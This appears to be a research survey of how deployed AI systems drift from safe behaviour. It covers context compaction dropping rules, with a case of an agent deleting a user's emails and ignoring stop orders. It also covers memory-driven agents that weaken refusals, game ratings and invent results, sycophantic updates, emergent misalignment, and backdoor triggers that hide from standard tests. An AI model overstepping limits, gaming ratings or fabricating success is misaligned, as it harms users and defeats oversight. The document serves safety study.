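Companies train chat models to answer in the character of a helpful assistant. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how far a model has moved from that character. They had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and recorded the models' internal activity. The difference in activity between the average role and the default assistant defines a line, and a reply's position on that line indicates how assistant-like it is.

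They then ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each kind of topic, with another model playing the user. In coding and writing help, the models stayed close to the assistant end. In therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI, all three moved well away from it. In a separate test, models further from the assistant end were more likely to answer a harmful request on the next turn (correlations of 0.39 to 0.52). In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts.

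On average, the models' replies drifted in one direction, but Lu and colleagues found little sign that the drift builds on itself. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the reply's position, but only about 10% of the change from the previous reply. The models mostly followed the conversation, and they could return. Qwen had taken on the role of a broker of insider information, but after several requests for practical explanations its replies returned to the assistant's range. It then refused a harmful question about half the time. None of the three was a frontier model, and none had reasoning training or used reasoning, so the experiment does not show how far today's commercial assistants drift.

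### Losing a rule when the context is summarised

When the context nears the model's limit, the software around the agent usually has a model summarise the work so far, then discards the old text and lets the agent continue from the summary. This process, called context compaction, can remove an instruction in a single step if the summary omits it.

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported an apparent case of an agent's behaviour changing during a task. She had connected OpenClaw, an open-source agent running on her Mac mini, to her email and told it to "suggest what you would archive or delete, don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026). This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. On her real inbox, the agent began deleting emails. Between 6:00 and 6:03 pm she asked what it was doing and told it three times to stop,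 but it carried on until she ran to the computer.

Goldman (2026) wrote in Fortune that the agent deleted the entire inbox, while TechBriefly (2026) put the number at more than 200 emails. Yue's own explanation is that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which lost her instruction. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* adds that another user blamed standing instructions to "be proactive". Yue replied that she had deleted all such instructions she could find but might have missed something, and that she had not worked that part out. Losing her instruction would explain why the agent started deleting emails, but not why it ignored three orders to stop.

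Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested whether compaction could produce such a failure. In each of 100 sessions, they gave an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b a similar instruction and a large inbox, compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and sent a message such as "continue". The agent never deleted anything without approval before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30 sessions. It did so in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) where the summary dropped the instruction, and in two of the 25 where the summary kept it. These results make Yue's explanation plausible but don't confirm it.

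An agent's risk of breaking a rule during a long task depends partly on where the rule is placed. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested seven models on nine tasks in which the agent had to obey a rule such as never emailing anyone outside the company. No model broke the rule while it was in the context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of runs. Violations did not rise when the rules were in the system message, which the software preserved. When the same rules came as a user's instruction, as Yue's did, violations rose by 50 percentage points. Violations rose far more for organisation-specific rules than for rules against things such as leaking personal data, which models tend to refuse to do anyway.

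Chen also swapped the model that wrote the summary and the model that acted on it. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the agent broke the rule, with 15 runs per cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | 93 | 53 | 33 |
| GLM | 13 | 7 | 7 |
| Claude | 60 | 53 | 47 |

GLM appears safe with its own summaries but unsafe with those written by other models. The summary matters more than the model that acts on it, so testing whether an agent obeys a rule that is still in view is a poor way to predict what it will do after compaction. Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, which causes more rules to be lost. With a 300-word limit, 88% of rules survived, compared with only 23% with a 15-word limit.

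Stronger models still drop rules from their summaries, though some drop far fewer. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild existing programs under three rules: no copying, no internet access and no work derived from the original. The summarising prompt explicitly asked for constraints to keep. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, those by GPT-5.4 omitted 1.76, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. In real coding sessions, summaries kept 81% of users' constraints, but they dropped about 36% of the instructions on how to work or what to leave alone, compared with 6% of those on what to build.

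Each summary builds on the previous one, so a missing rule stays missing unless somebody repeats it, and losses tend to accumulate even if each omission is accidental. On average, 0.92 of the three rules were missing after the first compaction and 1.93 after the tenth. Salle and colleagues did not show that the missing rules caused cheating. In their runs the cheating began before the first compaction, and an agent already breaking a rule may be less likely to restate it. For the two models with the largest contexts, task scores barely changed with the compaction threshold, so a developer who watched only the scores would not have noticed the loss.

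Keeping the rules outside the summary helps a lot. Chen copied them back in after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, and violations fell to zero. Wang and colleagues had a small model collect constraints from the user's messages and append them to the summary, which preserved more than 90% of them. In their inbox experiment, however, the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions even when they restated the rule straight after compaction. In the session they illustrate, the summary had also changed the task from suggesting deletions to making them, and restating the rule doesn't correct that.

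## What happens to safety when an agent keeps memories and rewrites its own tools?

Clearing an agent's context undoes the changes that built up during a task, unless the agent has saved some of its work. Researchers call an agent self-evolving if it uses the results of past tasks to change how it handles later ones. In most designs the weights stay frozen, and the agent stores what it learns from tasks in files outside the model.

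In a typical design, the agent finishes a task and receives feedback, which may be a test result, a customer's rating or its own assessment of how it did. A model summarizes the record of the task as a short lesson, and the software stores it. For each new task, the software retrieves the most similar lessons and adds them to the prompt, so the agent starts with a history that nobody tested.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list four parts of an agent that can change this way: its weights, its memory, its tools (programs it writes or downloads) and its workflow (the order in which several model calls pass work to each other). They found safety losses in all four; the next section covers the weights. Developers use these methods because they improve performance. SE-Agent, a coding agent that remembers past strategies, fixed 60% of 50 real software bugs with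 its memory and 46% without it.

### Refusals after harmless work

Shao and colleagues ran SE-Agent on Qwen3-Coder-480B, a large open-weight model, and let it collect strategies in memory over three rounds of bug fixing. They then gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of 160 requests to write malware. The model refused 99.4% of the requests without the memory and 54.4% with it. The share of successful attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. In the remaining quarter of cases with the memory, the model didn't refuse, but its code didn't count as a successful attack.

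This comparison changed the prompt's instructions as well as adding memory. The prompt without memory was a single sentence calling the model a helpful coding assistant. The prompt with memory also encouraged the model to use its earlier successes to complete the current task, and that encouragement may explain part of the drop.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, ran a broader test on seven models with fixed weights. The agents gathered experience only from harmless tasks. For the web tests, the software extracted reusable workflows from 812 tasks on mock websites, then froze the collection. The agents were then tested on the 100 harmful browser requests of BrowserART and 657 web cases from Agent-SafetyBench. In a simulated household, they learned from 269 harmless chores and were then tested on 269 hazardous ones from SafeAgentBench.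 The table gives the attack success rate, in per cent, before and after the agents received the stored experience.

| Model | BrowserART | Agent-SafetyBench | SafeAgentBench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 37 → 50 | 56.9 → 63.6 | 21.2 → 29.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17 → 23 | 34.6 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 39.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48 → 61 | 39.7 → 42.5 | 24.5 → 36.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 39 → 53 | 45.9 → 51.1 | 25.3 → 28.6 |
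| Qwen3-32B | 62 → 76 | 51.8 → 54.2 | 20.1 → 27.9 |
| Qwen3-14B | 62 → 73 | 56.2 → 58.1 | 20.4 → 29.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 65 → 77 | 56.6 → 58.4 | 15.6 → 21.2 |

After gaining experience, Claude carried out six more harmful requests per hundred on BrowserART. That could be chance, but the rate rose in all 21 comparisons. The odds that an agent carries out a harmful BrowserART request rose by a factor of about 1.5 for Claude and 1.7 to 1.9 for the other six agents. So Claude's rate after gaining experience is low mostly because it was low before. The increases are far smaller than SE-Agent's, and some on Agent-SafetyBench are under two percentage points.

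Zhao and colleagues also tested ReasoningBank, a system whose memory store keeps growing while the agent works. Attack success rose early and then levelled off, and it did not return to its starting rate for any model. In a longer run of more than 800 steps, attack success against Qwen3-32B on Agent-SafetyBench rose from about 52% to just over 55%, or roughly twenty more cases out of 657.

### Why harmless successes weaken refusals

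Zhao and colleagues attribute the effect to the content of the stored lessons. An agent has no reason to refuse a harmless task such as ordering a book, so a store built from such tasks contains no refusals, only advice on getting things done. ReasoningBank also keeps lessons from failed attempts, but failing at a harmless task usually means not finishing it, so those lessons are also about how to finish.

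The search step then attaches this advice to harmful requests, which often involve the same objects and steps as harmless ones. One hazardous request was to light a candle and put it in a cabinet. The software retrieved three lessons that are not dangerous by themselves: to find and activate key components such as lighting, to locate objects before moving them, and to break a task into steps. The agent applied all three and planned to put the lit candle in the cabinet.

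If this explanation is right, retrieving more lessons should do more damage. In the household, agents built on Qwen3-14B did consistently worse when they retrieved seven or nine lessons per task than when they retrieved one or three. Bigelow and colleagues found a similar pattern in their evidence-accumulation curves, where each further example of a persona made the next answer more likely to match it.

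Stored successes should also make an agent more likely to claim success on tasks it can't complete. Shao and colleagues tested this with 30 tasks that required tools they had disabled. With a memory of about 1,300 earlier plans, Qwen3-Coder-480B invented a result in 73.3% of the tasks, up from 63.3% without the memory, and GPT-4.1 went from 60% to 70%. Each increase is only three tasks, so this is weak support.

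The length that retrieved lessons add to a prompt explains little of their effect. Models may handle longer prompts worse, so Zhao and colleagues removed the lessons and padded the system instructions to the same length. GPT-4o carried out 37% of the BrowserART requests with no lessons, 51% with lessons and 38% with padding. For DeepSeek-V3.2 the figures were 48%, 64% and 49%. On SafeAgentBench, the padded prompts also gave rates near or below those of the original prompts.

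The padding is an imperfect control because it isn't presented as the agent's own experience, so it can't separate the effect of lessons about acting from the effect of any text that claims to come from past success. In another experiment that comes closer, Zhao and colleagues added experience from 50 harmful tasks to the store and varied whether it consisted of refusals, completed harmful actions or both. Completed actions raised attack success further, while refusals held it down, even when mixed with completed actions.

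GPT-4o succeeded at notably fewer harmless tasks once its memory contained refusals, which suggests that it had begun to refuse too much. The three other models tested this way showed the same trade-off between safety and usefulness in the household setting, where a mixed memory gave intermediate results on both.

Some of the measured loss of safety reflects a greater ability to complete tasks rather than less willingness to refuse. An agent that fails to break a window because it can't write a valid plan scores as safe. Three annotators examined the cases in which an agent had been safe without the lessons and unsafe with them. In some, the lessons had mainly shown the agent how to format its answer, so it could now complete a task it had previously failed. These made up 5% of GPT-4o's cases on BrowserART, but 26.5% of its household cases and 38.9% of Claude's. The annotators also had to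 choose one of three causes, all of which attributed the change to the lessons, although some answers would have changed anyway at the randomness setting used.

### Skills, tools and workflows

Some agents save whole procedures, called skills, usually as instruction files that later sessions can load. In an example from *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a user asks an agent to add a Git hook (a script that runs automatically during version control) that sends local configuration files to a team server, and to save this as the standard practice. Many tasks later, somebody asks only for the standard hooks, and the agent writes one that sends a file of secrets to an outside address. The paper uses this example to separate three steps: the agent must write the unsafe skill, a later task must retrieve it, and the agent must then follow it.

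The study tested 21 combinations of four agents, including Claude Code and OpenClaw, and several methods for evolving skills. Each episode alternated blocks of malicious tasks with related harmless ones, then ended with three harmless tasks in a new session. Only the skill library carried over between tasks, so any harm in the new session beyond what the agent did without a library must have come through it. All 21 combinations wrote unsafe skills, 19 retrieved them in the new session and 15 caused harm there. EvoSkill led to harm in 25% to 31% of the final tasks on every agent, while SkillOpt led to none. All the agents ran on the same model, MiniMax-M2.7, so these differences come from the surrounding software.

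When Mao and colleagues replaced the malicious tasks with harmless ones, average harm in the new session fell from 13.1% to 1.5%. Zhao's team found that harmless experience is enough to damage safety, but they tested whether an agent refuses harmful requests, while Mao's team tested whether it does harm when the request is innocent. Harmless experience could weaken an agent's refusals without teaching it to cause harm unprompted.

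The 1.5% average may also be spread unevenly across combinations. In two combinations studied more closely, harm averaged 16% with no malicious tasks. If those runs are comparable, these two account for the whole average, since 2 × 16 / 21 is about 1.5. In the same two, one bad skill was enough to raise harm sharply, to 35.3% after the first three malicious tasks, and six more malicious tasks raised it only to 41.3%.

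A tool that worked perfectly when the agent made it can still cause trouble later. Shao and colleagues describe an agent that wrote a program to make two folders identical, as the user wanted. It later reused the program to update one file in a company's live configuration folder, where a full synchronisation would have deleted all the other files. Another agent's program for removing personal details looked for names and phone numbers. When reused on medical records, it left in ages and postal codes that could identify patients. Both are examples of Leveson's asynchronous evolution, because the tool stayed the same while the task changed.

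In 25 pairs of tasks built around known security flaws, eight models created or reused tools unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average. The models were told in their prompt that creating helpful tools would earn a reward. The results don't include a rate for agents that start the second task without a stored tool, so we can't tell how much of the danger comes from reusing stored tools and how much from writing insecure code in the first place.

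A workflow can become less safe even though no part of it looks dangerous. Shao and colleagues used AFlow to search for the best way to arrange calls to a single model when solving programming problems. The best arrangement had the model generate three independent answers and then choose among them. Accuracy rose from 81.6% to 93.3%, but refusals on RedCode-Gen fell from 36.3% to 5.6% and successful attacks rose from 54.4% to 83.1%.

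Choosing the most complete of three answers can account for most of this fall in refusals, even if each call refuses as often as before. If each answer is independently a refusal with probability 0.363, and the final call picks a non-refusal whenever it has one, then all three answers are refusals 0.363³ = 4.8% of the time, close to the measured 5.6%. The match is partly luck, because real requests aren't equally likely to draw a refusal. In one example of the preference for complete answers, the final call chose a working botnet program over two versions that only pretended to contact a control server.

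### Learning to please the score

Shao and colleagues call it deployment-time reward hacking when an agent learns from its memory which actions earn high ratings and then takes them against the interests of its user or employer. They wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave the agent a memory of past actions and their ratings, followed by a new request. They inserted the memory using the prompt template of a system called AgentNet.

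In the service case, the memory showed that refunds had satisfied customers 99.5% of the time and explanations of policy 2% of the time. When a customer asked about the exchange policy, Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded their latest order. In the medical case, the memory listed a 99% success rate for reassurance and 1% for sending people to the emergency room, because past patients had been angry about false alarms. When a user reported being shot in the chest, Gemini suggested rest and deep breathing, and cited the satisfaction scores as its reason. Claude Sonnet 4, given a similar case, told the user to call an ambulance and explained that the low ratings came from people who had not been in danger.

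Without memory, none of the seven models made an unsafe choice. With memory, in one run, Gemini 2.5 Pro made unsafe choices in 39 of the 40 cases, Claude Sonnet 4 in 23 and GPT-5 in 14. GPT-5 made none in the sales or finance cases but made them in eight of the ten service cases. Shao and colleagues think models resist unsafe choices better when the stakes are obviously high.

The researchers wrote these memories by hand, and the prompt defined a successful interaction as a rating of 90 or more. The experiment therefore shows how models act on a lopsided record, but not whether they would produce one through their own work.

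In a second experiment, the record grew over 100 rounds as one copy of Qwen2.5-72B played the customers and another played the service agent. Every ten rounds, the researchers asked the agent ten test questions. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when safety suddenly collapsed, so a safety check at round 50 would have passed it. According to the logs, the agent received a high rating after granting an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, then adopted the rule that refunds bring good ratings.

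Memory can produce this kind of jump because a single new entry can appear in the prompt for every later question that resembles it. The evidence for the jump is weak, though. Each measurement uses ten questions, so one changed answer moves the rate by ten percentage points. The simulated customers may also have rewarded bad behaviour more than real ones would. One evaluator prompt that Shao and colleagues published for a sales scenario gives a high score only if the seller lies about what a drone can do.

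Models also did most of the grading in all three studies, but this seems a smaller problem than the artificial tasks. Human judges disagreed with the model judge on at most two of the 40 reward-hacking cases for any model. A second model judge counted 14 harmful combinations in Mao and colleagues' runs instead of 15. The short duration of the studies is a bigger concern. The service agent met 100 simulated customers and the skill-writing agents did 21 tasks per episode, while an office assistant might work for a year with the same memory.

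### The repairs and their costs

The simplest repair Shao and colleagues tried was to tell the agent that its memories were only for reference and that it must decide for itself. This raised SE-Agent's refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and did not make its bug fixing worse. It also cut unsafe choices in the reward-hacking cases from 71.8% to 51.4% on average. Adding a safety reminder to the model call that picks the final answer in the AFlow workflow helped less, raising the refusal rate from 5.6% to 13.1%.

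A warning worked much better for downloaded tools. The researchers hid malicious code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects and asked models to package the projects as tools. The most cautious model, Qwen3-235B, refused 7.3% of the 371 samples. When the prompt told it to assess safety first, it refused 69%. All the samples were malicious, so the test doesn't show how many clean projects the warning would make it reject. Shao and colleagues also recommend scanning each new tool for flaws and having a second model recheck it each time it is reused, but they did not test this.

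Mao and colleagues built a more elaborate repair, SafeEvolve. When the agent writes a skill, one model marks the unsafe passages and another may delete or narrow them, but not add text. Later the software ranks skills by usefulness minus risk and retires those involved in harm. A variant, SafeEvolve-UP, accepts a repaired skill only if it still works on a set of harmless tasks. The researchers tested both on OpenClaw against two existing security add-ons, SecureClaw and ClawKeeper, and against a version of SafeEvolve that accounted only for usefulness. The table gives the percentages for the harmless tasks in the new session.

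| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.3 | 53.3 |
| Usefulness only | 8.0 | 72.0 |
| ClawKeeper | 7.3 | 59.3 |
| SecureClaw | 4.7 | 60.0 |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0 | 40.7 |
| SafeEvolve-UP | 5.3 | 52.0 |

Each figure comes from 150 tasks, so SafeEvolve's lead over SecureClaw is a single task, six harmful ones against seven. SecureClaw's agents also completed many more tasks. But SafeEvolve cut the retrieval of unsafe skills much further, to 8.7% of tasks against SecureClaw's 24.7%, which might matter over a longer period. Discarding skills that weren't useful, without considering safety, removed more than half of the harm and gave the highest completion rate.

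None of these protections did much to stop the agents from carrying out openly malicious requests. The agents completed 70.4% of these requests without protection and between 66% and 69% with one. An operator can still reset such an agent by deleting its store. This would return SE-Agent to its 99.4% refusal rate, but the agent would again fix only 46% of the bugs.

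## What happens when a deployed model's weights are updated?

A change to a model's weights affects every task, whatever is in the context. Nobody can inspect it by opening a file, whereas an operator can read an agent's notes and delete any they distrust. Providers change weights by training a model further and replacing the old version. Customers change them by uploading examples to a provider's fine-tuning service or by training a downloaded model themselves. In at least one company's products, an automated process collects data from users and retrains the model every few hours.

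Users may not know that a model's weights have changed. OpenAI's GPT-4o kept its name in ChatGPT through five major updates to its personality and helpfulness in about a year. People who use a customer's product may not even know which model it runs on, or that somebody has retrained it.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this version as flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to appeal to the people judging them, without making the responses better.

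The problem came from reinforcement learning, the last stage of training. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

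An example with invented numbers shows how an extra signal can do this. Suppose a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total, the candid answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. At 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Once approval exceeds a third of the total, every training step on such prompts pushes the model toward flattery, even though the candid answer still scores higher on the primary signal. Rasmussen used "gradient" for the steady pull of cost and effort on people at work. Here user approval was also a literal gradient, since the training algorithm computes the direction of each step from the scores.

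OpenAI called this an early assessment. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish how heavily it weighted each signal, so outsiders can't check how much of the shift came from the ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement from earlier the same week, attributes the shift to too much focus on short-term feedback.

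The update generally did well in offline tests, which run a model on fixed sets of questions. OpenAI also gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, and they seemed to like it. But the A/B test counted thumbs-up ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, which is much the same thing that the training had just rewarded, so a model that had learned to please users would score well. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

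Some of the expert testers who talk to each model before launch had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI put the favourable numbers ahead of these impressions and launched, which it later called the wrong decision.

By Sunday, after two days of monitoring, the problem was clear to OpenAI. Its staff changed the system prompt that night to reduce the harm and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, and OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle updates, to test for sycophancy, and to let problems of behaviour block a launch when the metrics look good. (Medical regulators have approval rules for updates to algorithms; OpenAI made this decision under its own.)

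### Harmless training data can weaken refusals

Customers who fine-tune a model usually want it to do one job better. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested how fine-tuning affects a model's refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat with a single pass through widely used datasets of helpful answers, then gave them 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 rated each reply from 1 to 5, and the table shows the percentage that received a 5.

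| Model | Training data | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Alpaca | 5.5 | 31.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Dolly | 4.5 | 23.9 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Alpaca | 0.3 | 16.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | Dolly | 0.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat | LLaVA-Instruct (images) | 0 | 18.8 |

Safety declined unevenly, and malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning were consistently among the weaker categories. Larger training steps and smaller batches generally weakened refusals more, but more passes through the data did not. Deliberate attacks were far more effective. Training on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 1.8% to 88.8%. These models are old, but the experiment showed that a customer can weaken a model's refusals unintentionally.

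One explanation is catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an old skill while learning a new one because both depend on the same weights. Suppose a model's output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and the model has learned to answer 2 for the input (1, 1). A developer then trains it on one new example, the input (1, 0) with the answer 3. Training raises w₁ to 3 and leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is zero. The model now answers the new example correctly, but its answer for (1, 1) is 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. Weights of 3 and −1 would give both correct answers, but they fit the new example no better than 3 and 1 do.

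Data that consists only of helpful answers contains no refusals, like the stores of harmless experience in the last section, so training on it does not reinforce refusing. Qi and colleagues suggested two possible reasons refusals might weaken, which their experiments don't distinguish. One is forgetting, and the other is a tension between being helpful and being harmless, in which case training for helpfulness would weaken refusals even if the model forgot nothing.

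If forgetting is the cause, mixing old examples into the new data should help. In the toy model, training on both examples leads to 3 and −1. Qi and colleagues mixed refusals of harmful requests into the Alpaca data, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate fell from 31.8% to 21.8% with 250 refusals, 19.7% with 500 and 22.1% with 1,000, still well above the original 5.5%. The original model had learned to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback, and they did not expect a few hundred examples to match that.

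Continual learning is the repeated updating of a model from new data while it stays in use, and researchers in that field have worked on preventing forgetting for years. *Unforgotten Safety* (Alssum, Itani and colleagues, 2025) adapted several of their methods to protect a model's refusals when a customer customises it. Some limit how far the weights may move, some replay old examples, and some merge the new model with the old one. The best was DER, a replay method that also trains the model to keep giving its recorded outputs on the old examples. It outperformed existing safety-preserving methods without harming performance on the new task, whether the customer's data was harmless or poisoned. The models were small, with two to seven billion parameters, and customisation by a customer is closer to one update than to a year of repeated updates.

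*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) notes that most continual-learning methods aim to preserve task skills, not alignment. It calls the loss of alignment a structural property of fine-tuning, so that every further update carries some risk. That claim may be too strong, since Alssum and colleagues could prevent much of the loss. But Shao and colleagues also found alignment loss in agents that change their own weights.

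### Narrow training, broad misbehaviour

A model that has lost some of its refusals still produces harmful output only when someone asks for it. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also cause harmful behavior that nobody requested, an effect they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code that the user had not asked for and was not warned about. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts in conversations that had nothing to do with code.

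Betley and colleagues also trained models on two control datasets, one with the same requests answered with secure code and one with the same insecure code requested for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither produced broad misalignment, so insecure code by itself was apparently not the cause. The researchers suggested that in the class example, the request accounts for the insecure code without implying that the assistant is malicious.

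The rate of misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions asked. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) notes that Betley's team got misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions picked because their results were interesting, but only 6% of the time on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) showed in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* that the effect isn't limited to code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training GPT-4o on any of the sets of wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, and the subtly wrong ones had a slightly larger effect. After training on bad car advice, the model answered a request for quick money by suggesting a bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.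 Reinforcement learning had the same effect on the reasoning model o3-mini when a grader rewarded bad answers. Because a reward carries far less information than a written answer, the researchers inferred that general misalignment is easy to specify and that the model may already represent it.

They looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features, about 2.1 million here. Ten features had the most control over misalignment. The strongest responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding it to the ordinary GPT-4o's activity made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the misaligned models suppressed the bad behaviour. On this account, the model learned to imitate many characters from its original training text, including villains. Imitating a villain helps it predict bad car advice,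 so fine-tuning on such advice strengthens the villain character, and the model then gives harmful answers on unrelated topics too, such as robbing banks.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features induced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and tracing the features to a million web documents repeatedly turned up stories about villains and domination. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) raises another possibility, that harmful training damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. It proposes training a model on harmful data while forcing it to keep its characters distinct, to test whether the model can shift toward a villain without that damage.

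Other models are much less susceptible, at least to insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then fine-tuned 12 open models of 4 to 671 billion parameters, twice each. They counted a model as misaligned only if training on insecure code made it significantly worse than training on secure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, both above 200 billion parameters, met this standard in both runs, and three more did in one. Training on bad medical advice affected all 12. However, some of the test prompts concern people's safety, so they partly measure whether the model learned to give reckless advice, as it was trained to.

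Rates of misalignment also vary across newer experiments. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice gave misaligned answers to 27%, 35% and 27% of prompts from outside those fields. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with eight and nine billion parameters, on the same three kinds of advice mixed with ordinary chat data. Only one of the six resulting models was significantly misaligned, at a rate of 18%.

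### What reverses the effect, and what only hides it

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found that surprisingly little further training could repair GPT-4o after it had been fine-tuned on insecure code. Fine-tuning it again on about 120 examples of secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%. Fine-tuning it on correct health advice, which has nothing to do with code, reduced them to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some bad behaviours did not fully return to their original levels.

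Forgetting probably doesn't explain this. A hundred snippets of secure code contain nothing about bank robbery, so they can't have retaught the model that robbing banks is wrong. More likely, the model had kept its old character but stopped showing it. Forgetting is still a reasonable explanation for some of the lost refusals in Qi's experiments.

Developers can also try to stop training before the misalignment appears. Schreiber and Goldstein saved copies of their models every few steps. In five of the seven runs where insecure code caused misalignment, one saved copy had learned at least 90% of the coding task and was not yet significantly misaligned. OpenAI's service doesn't give customers these copies, so Schreiber and Goldstein instead cut GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default, which removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the task performance. When the training data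 was medical advice, stopping early never avoided misalignment without losing more than a tenth of the task performance.

Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that emergent misalignment is avoidable, but two findings cast doubt on this. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules on one narrow dataset and found no strong run that was better aligned at a similar or lower training loss. Both results could be right, because the loss can keep falling after a model has learned the skill. More seriously, when Schreiber and Goldstein tried adversarial prompts, the early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained version, although the early-stopped DeepSeek model resisted them as well as its secure-code counterpart.

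Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found similar hidden misbehaviour after two other repairs. In the first, they diluted insecure code with helpful chat data before training. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When a system prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, the rate was 25% for the model trained on 90% insecure code and 22.3% for one trained on only 20%. The corresponding rates for GPT-4.1 were 43.3% and 31.2%.

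The trigger can also be a topic unrelated to code, such as fishing. A version of GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 80% normal recipes and 20% poisonous fish recipes gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user said they were bored on a fishing trip, but never when they said they were bored on a road trip.

The second repair was further training on good data, which Wang and colleagues had also used. After 10,000 helpful examples, GPT-4o looked aligned on ordinary questions, but with the Python prompt it still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time, about ten times more often than without it. So the repair removes nearly all of the effect, but a standard test won't find what remains. In 2023, Qi and colleagues had deliberately planted such a trigger by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on harmful examples that all ended in three magic words, together with refusals of requests without them. The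 model then gave the most harmful kind of reply to 4.2% of harmful requests without the words and 63.3% of those with them.

Dubiński and colleagues also tested inoculation prompting, which Anthropic has used to train its production models. Developers add an instruction to the training data that makes the bad behaviour look requested, so that the model is less likely to become bad in general. This worked on ordinary questions. But after GPT-4.1 was trained to give false trivia answers under such an instruction, it gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions that included the same instruction. This happened 11.6% of the time if the training data came from GPT-4.1 itself, and 21.6% if it came from another model.

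A developer who tests an updated coding agent with ordinary questions could therefore miss misalignment that appears when a prompt asks for output as code, as many of the agent's daily requests do. Dubiński and colleagues found misaligned answers when only 5% of the training data was bad, once the prompt asked for Python. Examining the model's internal features may help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the villain feature became more active at the same 5%, although the behavioural tests still showed no misalignment.

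### How often deployed products update their weights

Most language models in use today have weights that stay fixed between releases. Cursor, which makes a code editor, wrote in September 2025 that most other providers train on static data and give users a new model only as a named release every few months. Companies don't have to publish their schedules, and OpenAI has updated a model between named releases without announcing it.

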